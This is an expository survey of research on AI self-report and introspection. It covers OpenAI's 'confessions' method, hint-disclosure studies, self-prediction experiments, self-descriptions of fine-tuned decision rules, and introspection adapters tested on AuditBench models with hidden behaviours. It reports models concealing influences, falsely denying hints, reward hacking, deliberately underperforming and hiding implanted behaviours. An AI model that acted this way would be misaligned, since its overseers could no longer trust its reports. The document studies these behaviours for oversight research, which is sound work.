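In 2025 OpenAI tested a method that asks a model to admit misbehavior in a report separate from its answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* and eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* describe the process. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user as usual. A separate system message then asks it to report how well it followed its explicit and implicit instructions, whether it cut corners or exploited the way its work was scored, and what it was uncertain about. OpenAI trained the model on tasks designed to provoke scheming,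 reward hacking and disregard for instructions.

The report's reward depends only on its honesty. If the model games a test and then admits it, it keeps the reward for the answer and earns another for the confession. Under a single combined reward, admitting it could lower the score for the answer, and the model might earn more reward by producing something that looks good and hides the problem.

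A confession, like the disclosure of a hint, can be wrong in two ways. A model may break a rule and report that it complied, so the developer misses a violation, or it may follow the rules and report a violation, so the developer investigates for nothing. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 answers, confesses to 45 of them, and falsely confesses in 5% of the other 950. The developer would receive about 93 confessions, and roughly half would be false, even though the model left only 5 violations unreported.

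A model may fail to report that it broke a word limit because it did so deliberately and withheld the fact, or because it miscounted the words and judged that it had complied. Rewarding honesty doesn't help the model find a counting mistake, which would take better counting. The method therefore suits deliberate violations better than errors the model hasn't noticed.

The separate reward also needs a judge with evidence of what the model did. A judge can compare an answer with its instructions or check whether a program passes its tests, but it can't easily check whether the professor's opinion influenced the answer unless someone runs the question without that opinion. Even an accurate confession may come only from rereading the answer, as it may when DeepSeek's proof generator assesses its own proofs.

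### Lack of access, habit or concealment

A model may leave out a hint for at least three reasons, which the basic test cannot distinguish. It may have no usable information that the hint changed its answer. It may have the information but follow a habit learned from written solutions, which argue from the subject matter and rarely say "I chose this because someone told me to". Or it may omit the hint because of what a reader would think or do.

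The model can usually see the hint in its prompt, but it may not know that it would have answered differently without the hint. It can produce the hinted answer without also working out the unhinted one. The black squares are the most likely case of this lack of access, since the small models almost never disclosed them, however many responses they wrote. Even there, the explanation is uncertain, because Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, disclosed them more often as the number of samples grew.

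For the other hints, the effects of training are hard to explain if models have no access to what influenced their answers. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, training on two kinds of hint raised disclosure of five other kinds from 8% to 43%, with few false admissions. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) separated access from disclosure more directly in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, by fine-tuning two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether a change to the prompt had altered their answers. The correlation between the models' predictions and what had actually happened rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention those influences in their explanations until reinforcement learning rewarded them for doing so.

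A model could have learned to make these predictions without privileged access, for instance from the general pattern that strongly worded opinions tend to affect answers to hard questions. Even so, the models had information about what influenced them that they left out of their explanations.

The version of Llama trained to ignore hints gives the clearest evidence of habit. It had learned from reasoning that did not use hints, and it kept writing that kind of reasoning even after it had learned from the reward to follow hints every time. Nobody had rewarded it for hiding anything. This closely fits the argument from imitation, since the model's answers came from one process and it had learned to explain them from examples of another.

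Reasoning models show a similar split between their reasoning and the final answer the user sees. In Young's keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of influenced cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 87.8% and 32.8%. It also reports that the answer alone mentioned the hint in only 0.5% of cases, which implies that the reasoning alone did so in about 55%. In those cases the model had access to the hint, since it had just written about it. Young describes the models as suppressing the admission, but final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning, and a rate of exactly zero could come from a format the model learned for its answers.

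If models had a general policy of hiding bad behaviour, they should be least likely to disclose the hints that make them look worst. Young found nearly the reverse. Models disclosed the stolen answer key most often and their own supposed earlier answer least often. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These results are evidence against such a policy, but they are not decisive, because a stolen answer key also stands out more in a prompt.

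Outright denial looks more like concealment than silence does. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but demonstrably used the hint. But a false denial can also be an imitation of what an honest solver would write. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) offers a better comparison. Its experimenters insert a fragment into the model's own reasoning that tells it to leave someone, such as Einstein, out of an answer. One version gives the mild reason that pseudo-scientists have misused his name, and the other expresses hatred of humans. The paper reports that the models don't admit to the influence. Admitting to the mild reason much more readily than to the hateful one would suggest concealment, while equal silence about both would fit habit better.

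A stronger test would keep the hint the same and change only the consequences of admitting to it. For example, the model could be told in some trials that a reviewer will reject any answer that relied on the professor. If the model omits the hint out of fixed habit, or because it can't tell that the hint influenced it, the disclosure rate should stay the same. If the rate fell while the model followed the hint just as often, it would be much harder to deny that the model was hiding something.

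## Training a model to predict its own behaviour

A model's prediction of what it will answer is much easier to check than its explanation of why. Developers can also record what the model does and train it on the records, so nobody has to write self-descriptions by hand.

### Predicting the second character

Binder and colleagues asked models, for example, what the second character of their response would be if someone gave them the words "Near the summits of Mount" to complete. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers found the right answers by giving the model the prompts themselves in separate conversations.

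They asked about a property of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the word "suppose" and complete the sentence. They also didn't allow written reasoning, which would have let the model write out its reply and then identify the property from that text.

They fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such questions, using its own recorded behaviour as the answers. The training questions came from six sets of prompts and the test questions from six others. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of the next country in a list, and then be tested on lists of animals.

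The main comparison involved a second model. The researchers trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama 3.1 70B, with Llama's behaviour as the answers, and then did the reverse. Average accuracy on the new sets of prompts was:

| Model whose behaviour is the target | Its own predictions, before training | Its own predictions, after training | The other model's predictions, after training |
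|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Llama's advantage in predicting its own behaviour suggests that it used information the examples did not contain. If it had learned only from the examples, perhaps by noticing that it tends to continue lists with common animals, GPT-4o should have done at least as well, because it saw the same examples and is the more capable model. The reverse comparison tests whether Llama was simply better at this kind of question. If so, it should also have predicted GPT-4o better than GPT-4o predicted itself.

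Binder and colleagues checked several other explanations. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The advantage also remained when they resampled the prompts to correct for the possibility that self-prediction training had made the models' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict.

The trained models could also predict how likely their different replies were. For example, a model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". Although training had shown each model only its most probable behaviour, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points on one such test. When the researchers trained a model on the other model's behaviour, the gap fell only to 21.3.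 Llama's improvement was clear for first words and second characters, but not for ethical choices or multiple-choice answers.

The evidence has limits. GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did. The published version of the paper adds a footnote saying that one model's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that nobody could derive it from the data. A better predictor might have found a pattern in Llama's behaviour that GPT-4o missed.

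### Changing the behaviour

A model that had memorised facts about itself would keep reporting them after its behaviour changed. To test for this, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. The training also changed how GPT-4o responded to prompts that were not in the training data.

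On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The difference was largest for questions about ethical choices, where 76.0% of predictions matched the new behaviour and 24.0% the old. It was much smaller when the model predicted the third character of its reply, where 24.9% matched the new behaviour and 18.3% the old.

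The predictions must therefore depend on something that changes along with the behaviour. But this experiment had no second model for comparison. Binder and colleagues argue, plausibly, that another model trained on the same 1,000 replies would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts, but they did not test this. They also found that fine-tuning on more replies made models lose the ability to predict themselves, though early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help.

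### Long replies and related tasks

Self-prediction failed when the property depended on a long reply. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. All the successes involved short replies or properties near the beginning of a reply.

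The training also transferred poorly to related tasks. On a broad test of models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, the self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.48 overall, and a version trained on similar tasks that did not require self-prediction scored 0.49. The self-trained model did much better at predicting its own tokens (0.41 against 0.26), but that part of the test is almost the task it was trained on. It showed no clear improvement at coordinating with a copy of itself or at deliberately underperforming.

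Training failed to give Llama an advantage over another model in predicting how it would respond to pressure from a user. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would change an answer if the user replied, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% it could have got by always giving the more common answer. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 76.5% of the time. A user who wants to know whether Llama will give way under pressure could therefore get an equally good prediction from another model trained on the same records.

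### Judgments about grammar

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without training them to predict themselves, and found no such advantage. They used questions about language because a model's own preferences are easy to measure there. Take two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The dogs bark" (S₁) and "The dogs barks" (S₂). The direct measure of the model's preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

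where P is the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence. If the two logarithms are −12 and −15, ΔDirect is 3, which means that the model is about 20 times as likely to produce the first sentence as the second.

For the second measure, ΔMeta, the researchers asked the model to answer "1" or "2" to say which sentence was better English. They took the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, then repeated the question with the sentences in the other order and averaged the two differences. This cancels out the effect of any general preference for answering "1".

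They then calculated how closely model A's ΔMeta followed model B's ΔDirect across many pairs of sentences, for every combination of models. If A has access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than B's. But that would also happen if A and B had learned different things about English. The researchers therefore compared each model with others of varying similarity, including near copies, and checked whether its ΔMeta followed its own ΔDirect more closely than similarity alone would predict.

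On 294 sentence pairs that had produced some disagreement, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. After the researchers accounted for similarity between models, a model's answers followed its own probabilities slightly less closely than expected, which gave no evidence of self-knowledge. The models did understand the questions, since their answers and probabilities both usually favoured the grammatical sentence. They seem to have drawn on partly separate knowledge to judge sentences and to produce them.

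A simpler test, in which the models chose the better of two words to continue a passage, gave the same result. Some passages came from Wikipedia or recent news, while others were grammatical nonsense or random sequences of words. Nonsense has no right continuation, so the choice can depend more on the model's own preferences.

### Does training explain the conflict?

Song and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Binder's models had trained on their own outputs and because Binder's team hadn't explicitly controlled for how similar the models were.

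The first reason fits the evidence from models not trained to predict their own behaviour. In Binder's experiment, GPT-4o did only slightly better before this training than it would have by always giving the most common answer, and the other models did no better than this baseline. So the two studies roughly agree about such models.

But training doesn't always produce an advantage. It didn't for "Are you sure?" or in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which trained two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt changed. Both improved a great deal, but each was equally good at judging claims about the other model when trained on that model's data. The models were much smaller than Binder's and the questions were different, so the result limits his finding but doesn't refute it.

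The two studies also used different kinds of question. Binder's was about the model's own reply, while "Which sentence is better English?" can be answered correctly from what a model has learned about grammar, without considering what it would write. Similarly, a person who says "ain't" at home may still call it incorrect when a teacher asks. The nonsense passages reduce this problem because they have no correct answer, but the question was still which word was better, rather than which word the model would produce. The result shows that models don't use their own probabilities for such judgments, though they might still be able to report those probabilities if trained to.

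Similarity remains a serious objection to Binder's comparison, because GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and differ in data, size and training. A fairer test would compare how well Llama and a near copy, trained on the same records, predict Llama's behaviour. It should focus on prompts where the two behave differently, since elsewhere the copy could predict Llama correctly just by predicting itself.

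Lindsey accepts the two studies' finding that models are better at predicting their own behaviour than that of other models. He attributes this to a model's privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but does not think the finding shows that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, claim that such an advantage exists without special training. The π stands for a model's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the text so far. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

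- **Word prediction.** The model predicts a particular word, such as the second, of the answer it would give to a question.
- **Ethical dilemmas.** The model predicts which of two actions it would choose after reasoning at length, without doing the reasoning.
- **Recognising the prompt.** The model sees a text it wrote and several similar prompts, and picks the one that produced the text.
- **Clues.** The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

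They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy at predicting words ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Every model scored above 90% on the clues, so that task barely distinguishes them. Scores for recognising the prompt ranged from 36% to 61%, but they are hard to interpret because the main text describes five candidate prompts and the appendix shows three. Guessing would be right 20% of the time with five prompts and 33% with three.

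On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This is weaker evidence of privileged access than Binder's result, because the other models weren't trained on the behaviour they had to predict. A fair test would first train them on examples of it. The comparison also doesn't control for similarity between models.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a related result for explanations. Other models predicted a model's behaviour after seeing an explanation of one of its answers. The model's own explanation helped them more than one from a different model that had given the same answer. But the different model always came from another family, so an explanation from a more similar model might have helped as much.

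Naphade and colleagues claim that introspection arises from ordinary training, largely on the basis of a small experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions with replies whose first or second word was a label drawn at random from a set of 50. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be, a question it hadn't seen in training, and allowed only the 50 labels as answers. The model had learned to give the right label more often.

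This shows that a model can predict its answers using what it learned from answering questions, without seeing any examples of prediction. But training on random labels is unusual, and the experiment had no second model for comparison. The paper's explanation is that the model learns to associate each prompt with its label, and that this association carries over to questions about the prompt. If so, the model may need no information about itself beyond the association that produces the answer.

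### Answering the question instead of looking inward

Suppose someone asks you, "If I asked you whether Abraham Lincoln was the 14th American president, would you say yes?" You remember that he was the 16th and reply that you would say no. To predict your own behaviour correctly, you only had to answer the question about Lincoln. You didn't need to examine your beliefs or know anything about how you answer questions.

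A sceptic can explain Binder's result in the same way. The hypothetical question contains the prompt, so when the network processes "Near the summits of Mount", it computes probabilities for the next word, as it does after any text. If "Fuji" is the most probable word, later passes could use that result to pick out its second character. The network would need the prompt, the completion and some information about spelling, but it would not need to represent the completion as something it would say.

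Binder's team proposed much the same mechanism, called self-simulation, in which the model first computes its reply internally and then computes a property of that reply. They left this as speculation for others to test. The sceptic mainly disputes whether this process should be called introspection.

Self-simulation would explain most of the results. If GPT-4o completes the sentence internally, it gets its own completion, not Llama's, so Llama has an advantage in predicting itself that more examples can't easily remove. Fine-tuning that changes the completion also changes the prediction. If the internal computation produces several possible completions with different probabilities, the model can predict how often each property will occur. A model can't compute a whole film review before the first word of its answer, which would explain the failures with long replies.

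It may also explain the "Are you sure?" result. A model can't read off whether it will change its answer as easily as it can read off a letter, because the change depends on how it replies after a user challenges its first answer. Both models may instead have learned which kinds of question usually lead Llama to change its answer, and GPT-4o could learn that from the records as well as Llama could.

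### What remains of the claim

Even on the sceptic's account, Llama's predictions do not imitate what people write about themselves. Nobody had published the second character of Llama's reply to each prompt, and the training answers came from measurements of the model. A prediction made by self-simulation would also depend on the computation that produces the behaviour. If correct, it would therefore meet Lindsey's first three conditions, but not necessarily the fourth, which requires the network to represent the state as its own.

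Singh and colleagues draw a similar distinction between privileged access and second-order computation, in which the network further processes a representation of its own processing. Binder's comparison is relevant to privileged access. Identifying a letter in "Fuji" requires a second step, but that step could use only the word, rather than a representation of the network's own processing.

Whether self-simulation gives a model privileged access depends on whether an outsider can run the model. An outsider who can only study past behaviour is at a disadvantage, but one who can run the model gets the right answer by running the prompt. The definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* compares the model with a third party using no more computation, so self-prediction would fail to meet it if the third party is allowed to run the model. Binder and colleagues concede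 that running the model is easier than asking it for a prediction. Predictions would be more useful for behaviour that takes a long time to produce, but the models failed to predict such behaviour.

Like well-calibrated confidence, a correct prediction gives no information about how the model produces the behaviour, because self-simulation gives the model the result but not the steps that led to it.

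Experimenters can test whether a model does more than answer the question by finding cases where its immediate answer and its eventual behaviour differ. The dilemmas in Introspect-Bench do this. The researchers measured the probabilities of the two actions after the model had reasoned at length (p), when it predicted that outcome (p′), and when it answered at once (p*). They compared these with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

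KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model chooses the first action 80% of the time after reasoning, predicts 70%, and chooses it 50% of the time when answering at once. The divergence is about 0.03 for the prediction and 0.19 for the immediate answer. For GPT-5.2, the prediction was on average much closer to the eventual choice than the immediate answer was.

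A model that merely gave its immediate answer when asked for a prediction wouldn't produce this difference. But asking a model to predict the outcome of careful reasoning may also make it consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers found some support for this in another model, Qwen3-32B. When they asked it for a prediction, its attention in one late layer spread over more of the text. Transferring that attention pattern to the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the prediction and the immediate answer at that layer. They conjecture that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model's predictions may have been more accurate because it had answered the dilemma better.

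A more direct test would replace the model's internal representation of "Fuji" with "Everest" while it predicts the second character of its reply, using the method Lindsey's team used to replace Texas with California. If the answer changes from "u" to "v", the model is getting the letter from a simulated reply. To find out whether it can do more than simulate a reply, an experimenter could train it to give a false answer about Lincoln only when a message begins with a certain code word, then describe such a message without quoting it. A model that only answers the question would predict "no", and one with some knowledge of its habit would predict "yes".

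## Asking a fine-tuned model to describe its own decision rule

A model can correctly predict its reply without explaining what led to it. To judge such an explanation, an experimenter has to know the real rule behind the model's choices. One way to know it is to pick a rule and fine-tune the model on many choices that follow it. The experimenter then asks the model, in a new conversation, how it chooses. The model can't repeat the rule from the training examples, which never state it, or infer the rule by rereading its choices, which aren't in the conversation.

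### Risk-taking and insecure code

Betley, Bao and colleagues used this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). In one experiment, they trained models to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to a smaller guaranteed reward. The examples didn't label either option as risky. In another, they trained models to write code with security flaws. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues note in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that the models could report such tendencies with significant accuracy.

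In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on open models from Google and Alibaba. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted how often the answer matched the model's learned behaviour. They also repeated a third experiment, in which a model learns to steer the user into saying a secret word.

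They wanted to know how small a change to the network would be enough. Instead of retraining the whole network, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights alone. Their smallest adapter changed a single layer. If x is the input to that layer and W its original weights, the output becomes

Wx + c(a · x)b,

where training sets the vectors a and b, and c is a constant. Since a · x is a single number, this adapter can only push the activations along one direction, b, by an amount that depends on the text. The researchers also tried adding one fixed vector to the activations, whatever the text. The share of answers that fitted the learned behaviour was:

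| Learned behaviour | Large adapter, all layers | Smallest adapter, one layer | One fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Making the user say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The questions alone don't explain the high scores. When the researchers gave a model the vector for risk and asked about its code, or the vector for insecure code and asked about risk, only 10–22% of the answers described the behaviour they asked about. But a single vector is a very simple change to credit with producing self-knowledge.

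### One description for both choice and report

A sceptic can explain these results without assuming that the model introspects. Suppose a base model continues a story in which Spider-Man has to choose between stopping a robbery and keeping a date, then predicts in a separate dialogue how Spider-Man would describe himself. The choice and the description will probably agree, because the model draws on what it has learned about Spider-Man for both and doesn't have to examine itself.

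The AI assistant is also a character whose lines the model predicts. If training on gambles leaves the network with something like "the assistant likes risk", the model will choose gambles and also describe the assistant as a risk-taker, even though no training example described it this way. This is because training adjusts whatever the model uses to produce the choices, which may be a description of the character.

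Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence for something close to this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained adapters for Google's Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices, then examined what an adapter added to the activations at 40 positions, half from a training example and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The added vectors nearly all lay along the same line. For the model that had learned to play safe, the output words closest to this direction included "cautious", "lowering", "clarinet" and Chinese and Japanese words for "reduce". When the researchers trained a fixed vector on the choices from scratch, it changed the model's self-description about as well as the adapter did.

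Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them for many tasks. Fine-tuning pushes the activations towards the relevant concept, which affects both the model's choices and its self-description. The adapter also applied this push to text about Trafalgar, so the effect isn't specific to the assistant. The model may have learned something closer to "everyone likes risk". An experimenter could check this by asking the trained model whether a stranger would prefer risk or safety. If that answer changed as much as the self-description did, the model would have learned little about itself in particular.

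In the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to gamble only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger. A general push towards risk doesn't by itself give a model the information that its risk-taking depends on a trigger. Betley and colleagues got better results on this task, so the failure may be particular to Gemma or to the training method.

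The sceptic's explanation is easy to confuse with what Morris and Plunkett (2025) call "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They point out that fine-tuning could make a report accurate without the report depending on the state it describes. For instance, the same training examples might change both the part of the network that makes choices and a separate part that produces self-descriptions, so that the two agree. If a developer later altered only the part that makes choices, the model would keep giving its old self-description, which would now be wrong.

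On the Spider-Man account, by contrast, the same internal description drives the choice and the report, so changing that description changes both. Such a report would meet Lindsey's grounding condition, but not necessarily his fourth condition, that the network represents the state as its own.

### Randomly drawn weights

"Risk" and "insecure code" are ready-made concepts with familiar names. Plunkett and colleagues made the rule harder to guess by using random numbers. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, and for each decision-maker the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher score,

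score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where w is the weight of an attribute and x is its value on a common scale. Here is an invented example for Macbeth, with the attributes on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −54 | −24 |
| Ceiling height | 80 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 16 | 56 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 12 |
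| Quiet | −10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −8 | −3 |
| Walkability | 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12 | 20 |
| **Score** | | | | **−24** | **61** |

Macbeth picks B. Common sense wouldn't suggest these weights, because most buyers want more space and less noise.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The examples showed the two options and the choice, but never the weights. Because a model might not learn the intended weights exactly, the researchers estimated the weights each model was using. They had each model make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best account for a set of choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is no straight-line relationship.

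In separate conversations, the researchers then told each model to imagine being a decision-maker, such as Macbeth choosing between two condos, and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They averaged ten reports per decision-maker. As a control, they asked the same questions of the original models, which had not been fine-tuned on the choices.

Finally, they trained the models on accurate reports. A model saw the right weights for 50 of the decision-makers and had to report the weights for the other 50, and the researchers then swapped the two halves. To find out whether this training carried over, they also tested the models on 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models had never learned any weights. The correlations between reported weights and the weights the models were using were:

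| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model (control) | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New decision-makers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New decision-makers, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line can predict from the other. For GPT-4o, this share rose from about 29% to 55%. Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation observed in people reporting their own weights, so the trained models came fairly close.

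The researchers deliberately used the weights they had drawn as the training answers, rather than the weights they had estimated from the models' choices. A model's departures from the drawn weights probably reflected common sense, such as a lingering preference for larger condos, and the researchers didn't want it to score well merely by learning to report those departures. As a result, they trained the models on slightly inaccurate self-descriptions.

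The results for new decision-makers are useful but harder to interpret. Here the models relied on their existing ideas about what Jean Valjean would want, so general knowledge could guide both the choices and the reports. Part of the gain may also come from understanding the question better. A model could take "how heavily" it weights something to mean only how important it is. If it prefers small condos, it might then report 60 for floor area when the right answer is −60. Examples with negative weights would correct that mistake without improving the model's access to its preferences.

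The regression also uses only the model's choices, so it can't show how the network compares the options. A network could make the same choices without adding up five weighted numbers, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying the 1. A user could still learn from accurate weights what affects the model's choices and by how much.

### Whether random weights answer the sceptic

The random weights rule out the simplest version of the Spider-Man account. No ready-made concept matches Macbeth's five weights, and a constant push towards "small condos" would make the model choose wrongly for decision-makers with different tastes. The model has to learn something specific about each of the 100 decision-makers. The control also shows that the model isn't guessing from common sense.

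But they don't rule out a shared description. The question was about Macbeth, so the experiment closely resembles the Spider-Man example. Training could build a detailed record of Macbeth's tastes, which the model could use both to choose for him and to report his weights. Another model trained on the same 5,000 choices might report the weights just as well.

A record of this kind could hold exact numbers. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model was trained on inputs and outputs of a function, such as 3x + 2, under a meaningless codename. It could then describe the function in words or code. Adding a single vector only where the codename appeared was enough to produce this ability. The model was describing a function it had learned about rather than introspecting.

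Plunkett and colleagues accept much of this. They say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting, and that training on the choices may also have disposed the models to report the weights accurately. To learn more, researchers have to look inside the network and see whether it uses the same parts for the choices and the reports.

### When reports become accurate

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They trained adapters on the choices of 100 characters with random weights and never trained the models to report the weights. At intervals they measured how well the model's choices followed the intended weights, and how well its reports matched its choices. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the two developed at different times:

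| Saved version of the model | Choices and intended weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1,000, the model had learned most of what it needed to choose for the characters, but it could hardly report what it had learned. Further practice at choosing made its reports accurate. So learning a preference doesn't automatically make it available for self-description, contrary to a simple version of the Spider-Man account.

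The delay doesn't occur in every model. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports didn't become accurate, and the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, accurate reports either developed together with good choices or didn't develop at all. When the researchers let the Qwen model reason in writing at test time, the early collapse in accuracy mostly disappeared. They had picked the 32B model's training settings from 15 combinations, partly because its reports were accurate, so the result shows what is possible but may not be typical.

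To find where the model stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers. The model from checkpoint 3,000 responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the one from checkpoint 1,000, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. The researchers then tried to produce this shift deliberately in the 14B model, whose reports are normally inaccurate. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only late layers had no such benefit. They suspect that the network already has machinery for putting preferences into words, which can use a preference only if an earlier layer has supplied it.

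In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small extra adapter for one new character at a time, on top of either the early or the late checkpoint. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the late-checkpoint model reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the extra adapter contributed to the choice and to the report, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Both groups relied most on layer 38 for reporting. The accurate reporters also relied most on that layer for choosing, while the inaccurate ones relied most on layer 49.

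Those contributions are estimates, so the researchers also tested them directly. They switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect.

This is good evidence against separate causes for the choices and the reports, at least in the accurate reporters. It supports the sceptic's mechanism, because one stored preference seems to produce both. But it also makes the reports more trustworthy, because they depend on what drives the choices. The evidence doesn't show whether the model represents the preference as its own, and the preference belonged to a fictional character anyway. The similarity scores also overlap too much to show whether an individual model reports accurately. Within the early checkpoint, the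 scores correlated only weakly (0.20) with how accurately the model reported each character's weights.

### Training an adapter to report hidden behaviour

A developer who checks a model for unwanted behaviour doesn't know the right answer beforehand. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, therefore trained on models whose behaviour they knew and tested on others. Starting mostly from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, they fine-tuned hundreds of variants, each with an implanted behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one further adapter, A, to make each variant describe its own behaviour. If Δᵢ is the change that implanted behaviour i, and bᵢ is a first-person description of it, training minimises the average of

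−log p(bᵢ | question, model + Δᵢ + A).

This training changes only the adapter, A, which is the same for every variant. A therefore can't score well by memorising one description and has to use the differences between variants. In a second stage, the researchers sampled reports, had another model score them against the truth, and trained A to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of one auditing tool and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines the network's internals. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

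The investigator could also chat with the model and made ten guesses, so the 59% doesn't measure self-report alone. The comparison with other tools suggests that the model's own reports helped somewhat more than other ways of examining it, but an outsider could find most of these behaviours without them.

The adapter's main weakness is false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33.0% of responses claimed some behaviour of this kind, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform. If one model in ten underperformed deliberately, a single report of it would raise the probability that a given model does so from 10% to only about 19%. A developer would have to compare the rate over many responses with the rate in other models. Even then, the researchers warn, the two models might differ from the rest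 in some unrelated way that the adapter picks up.

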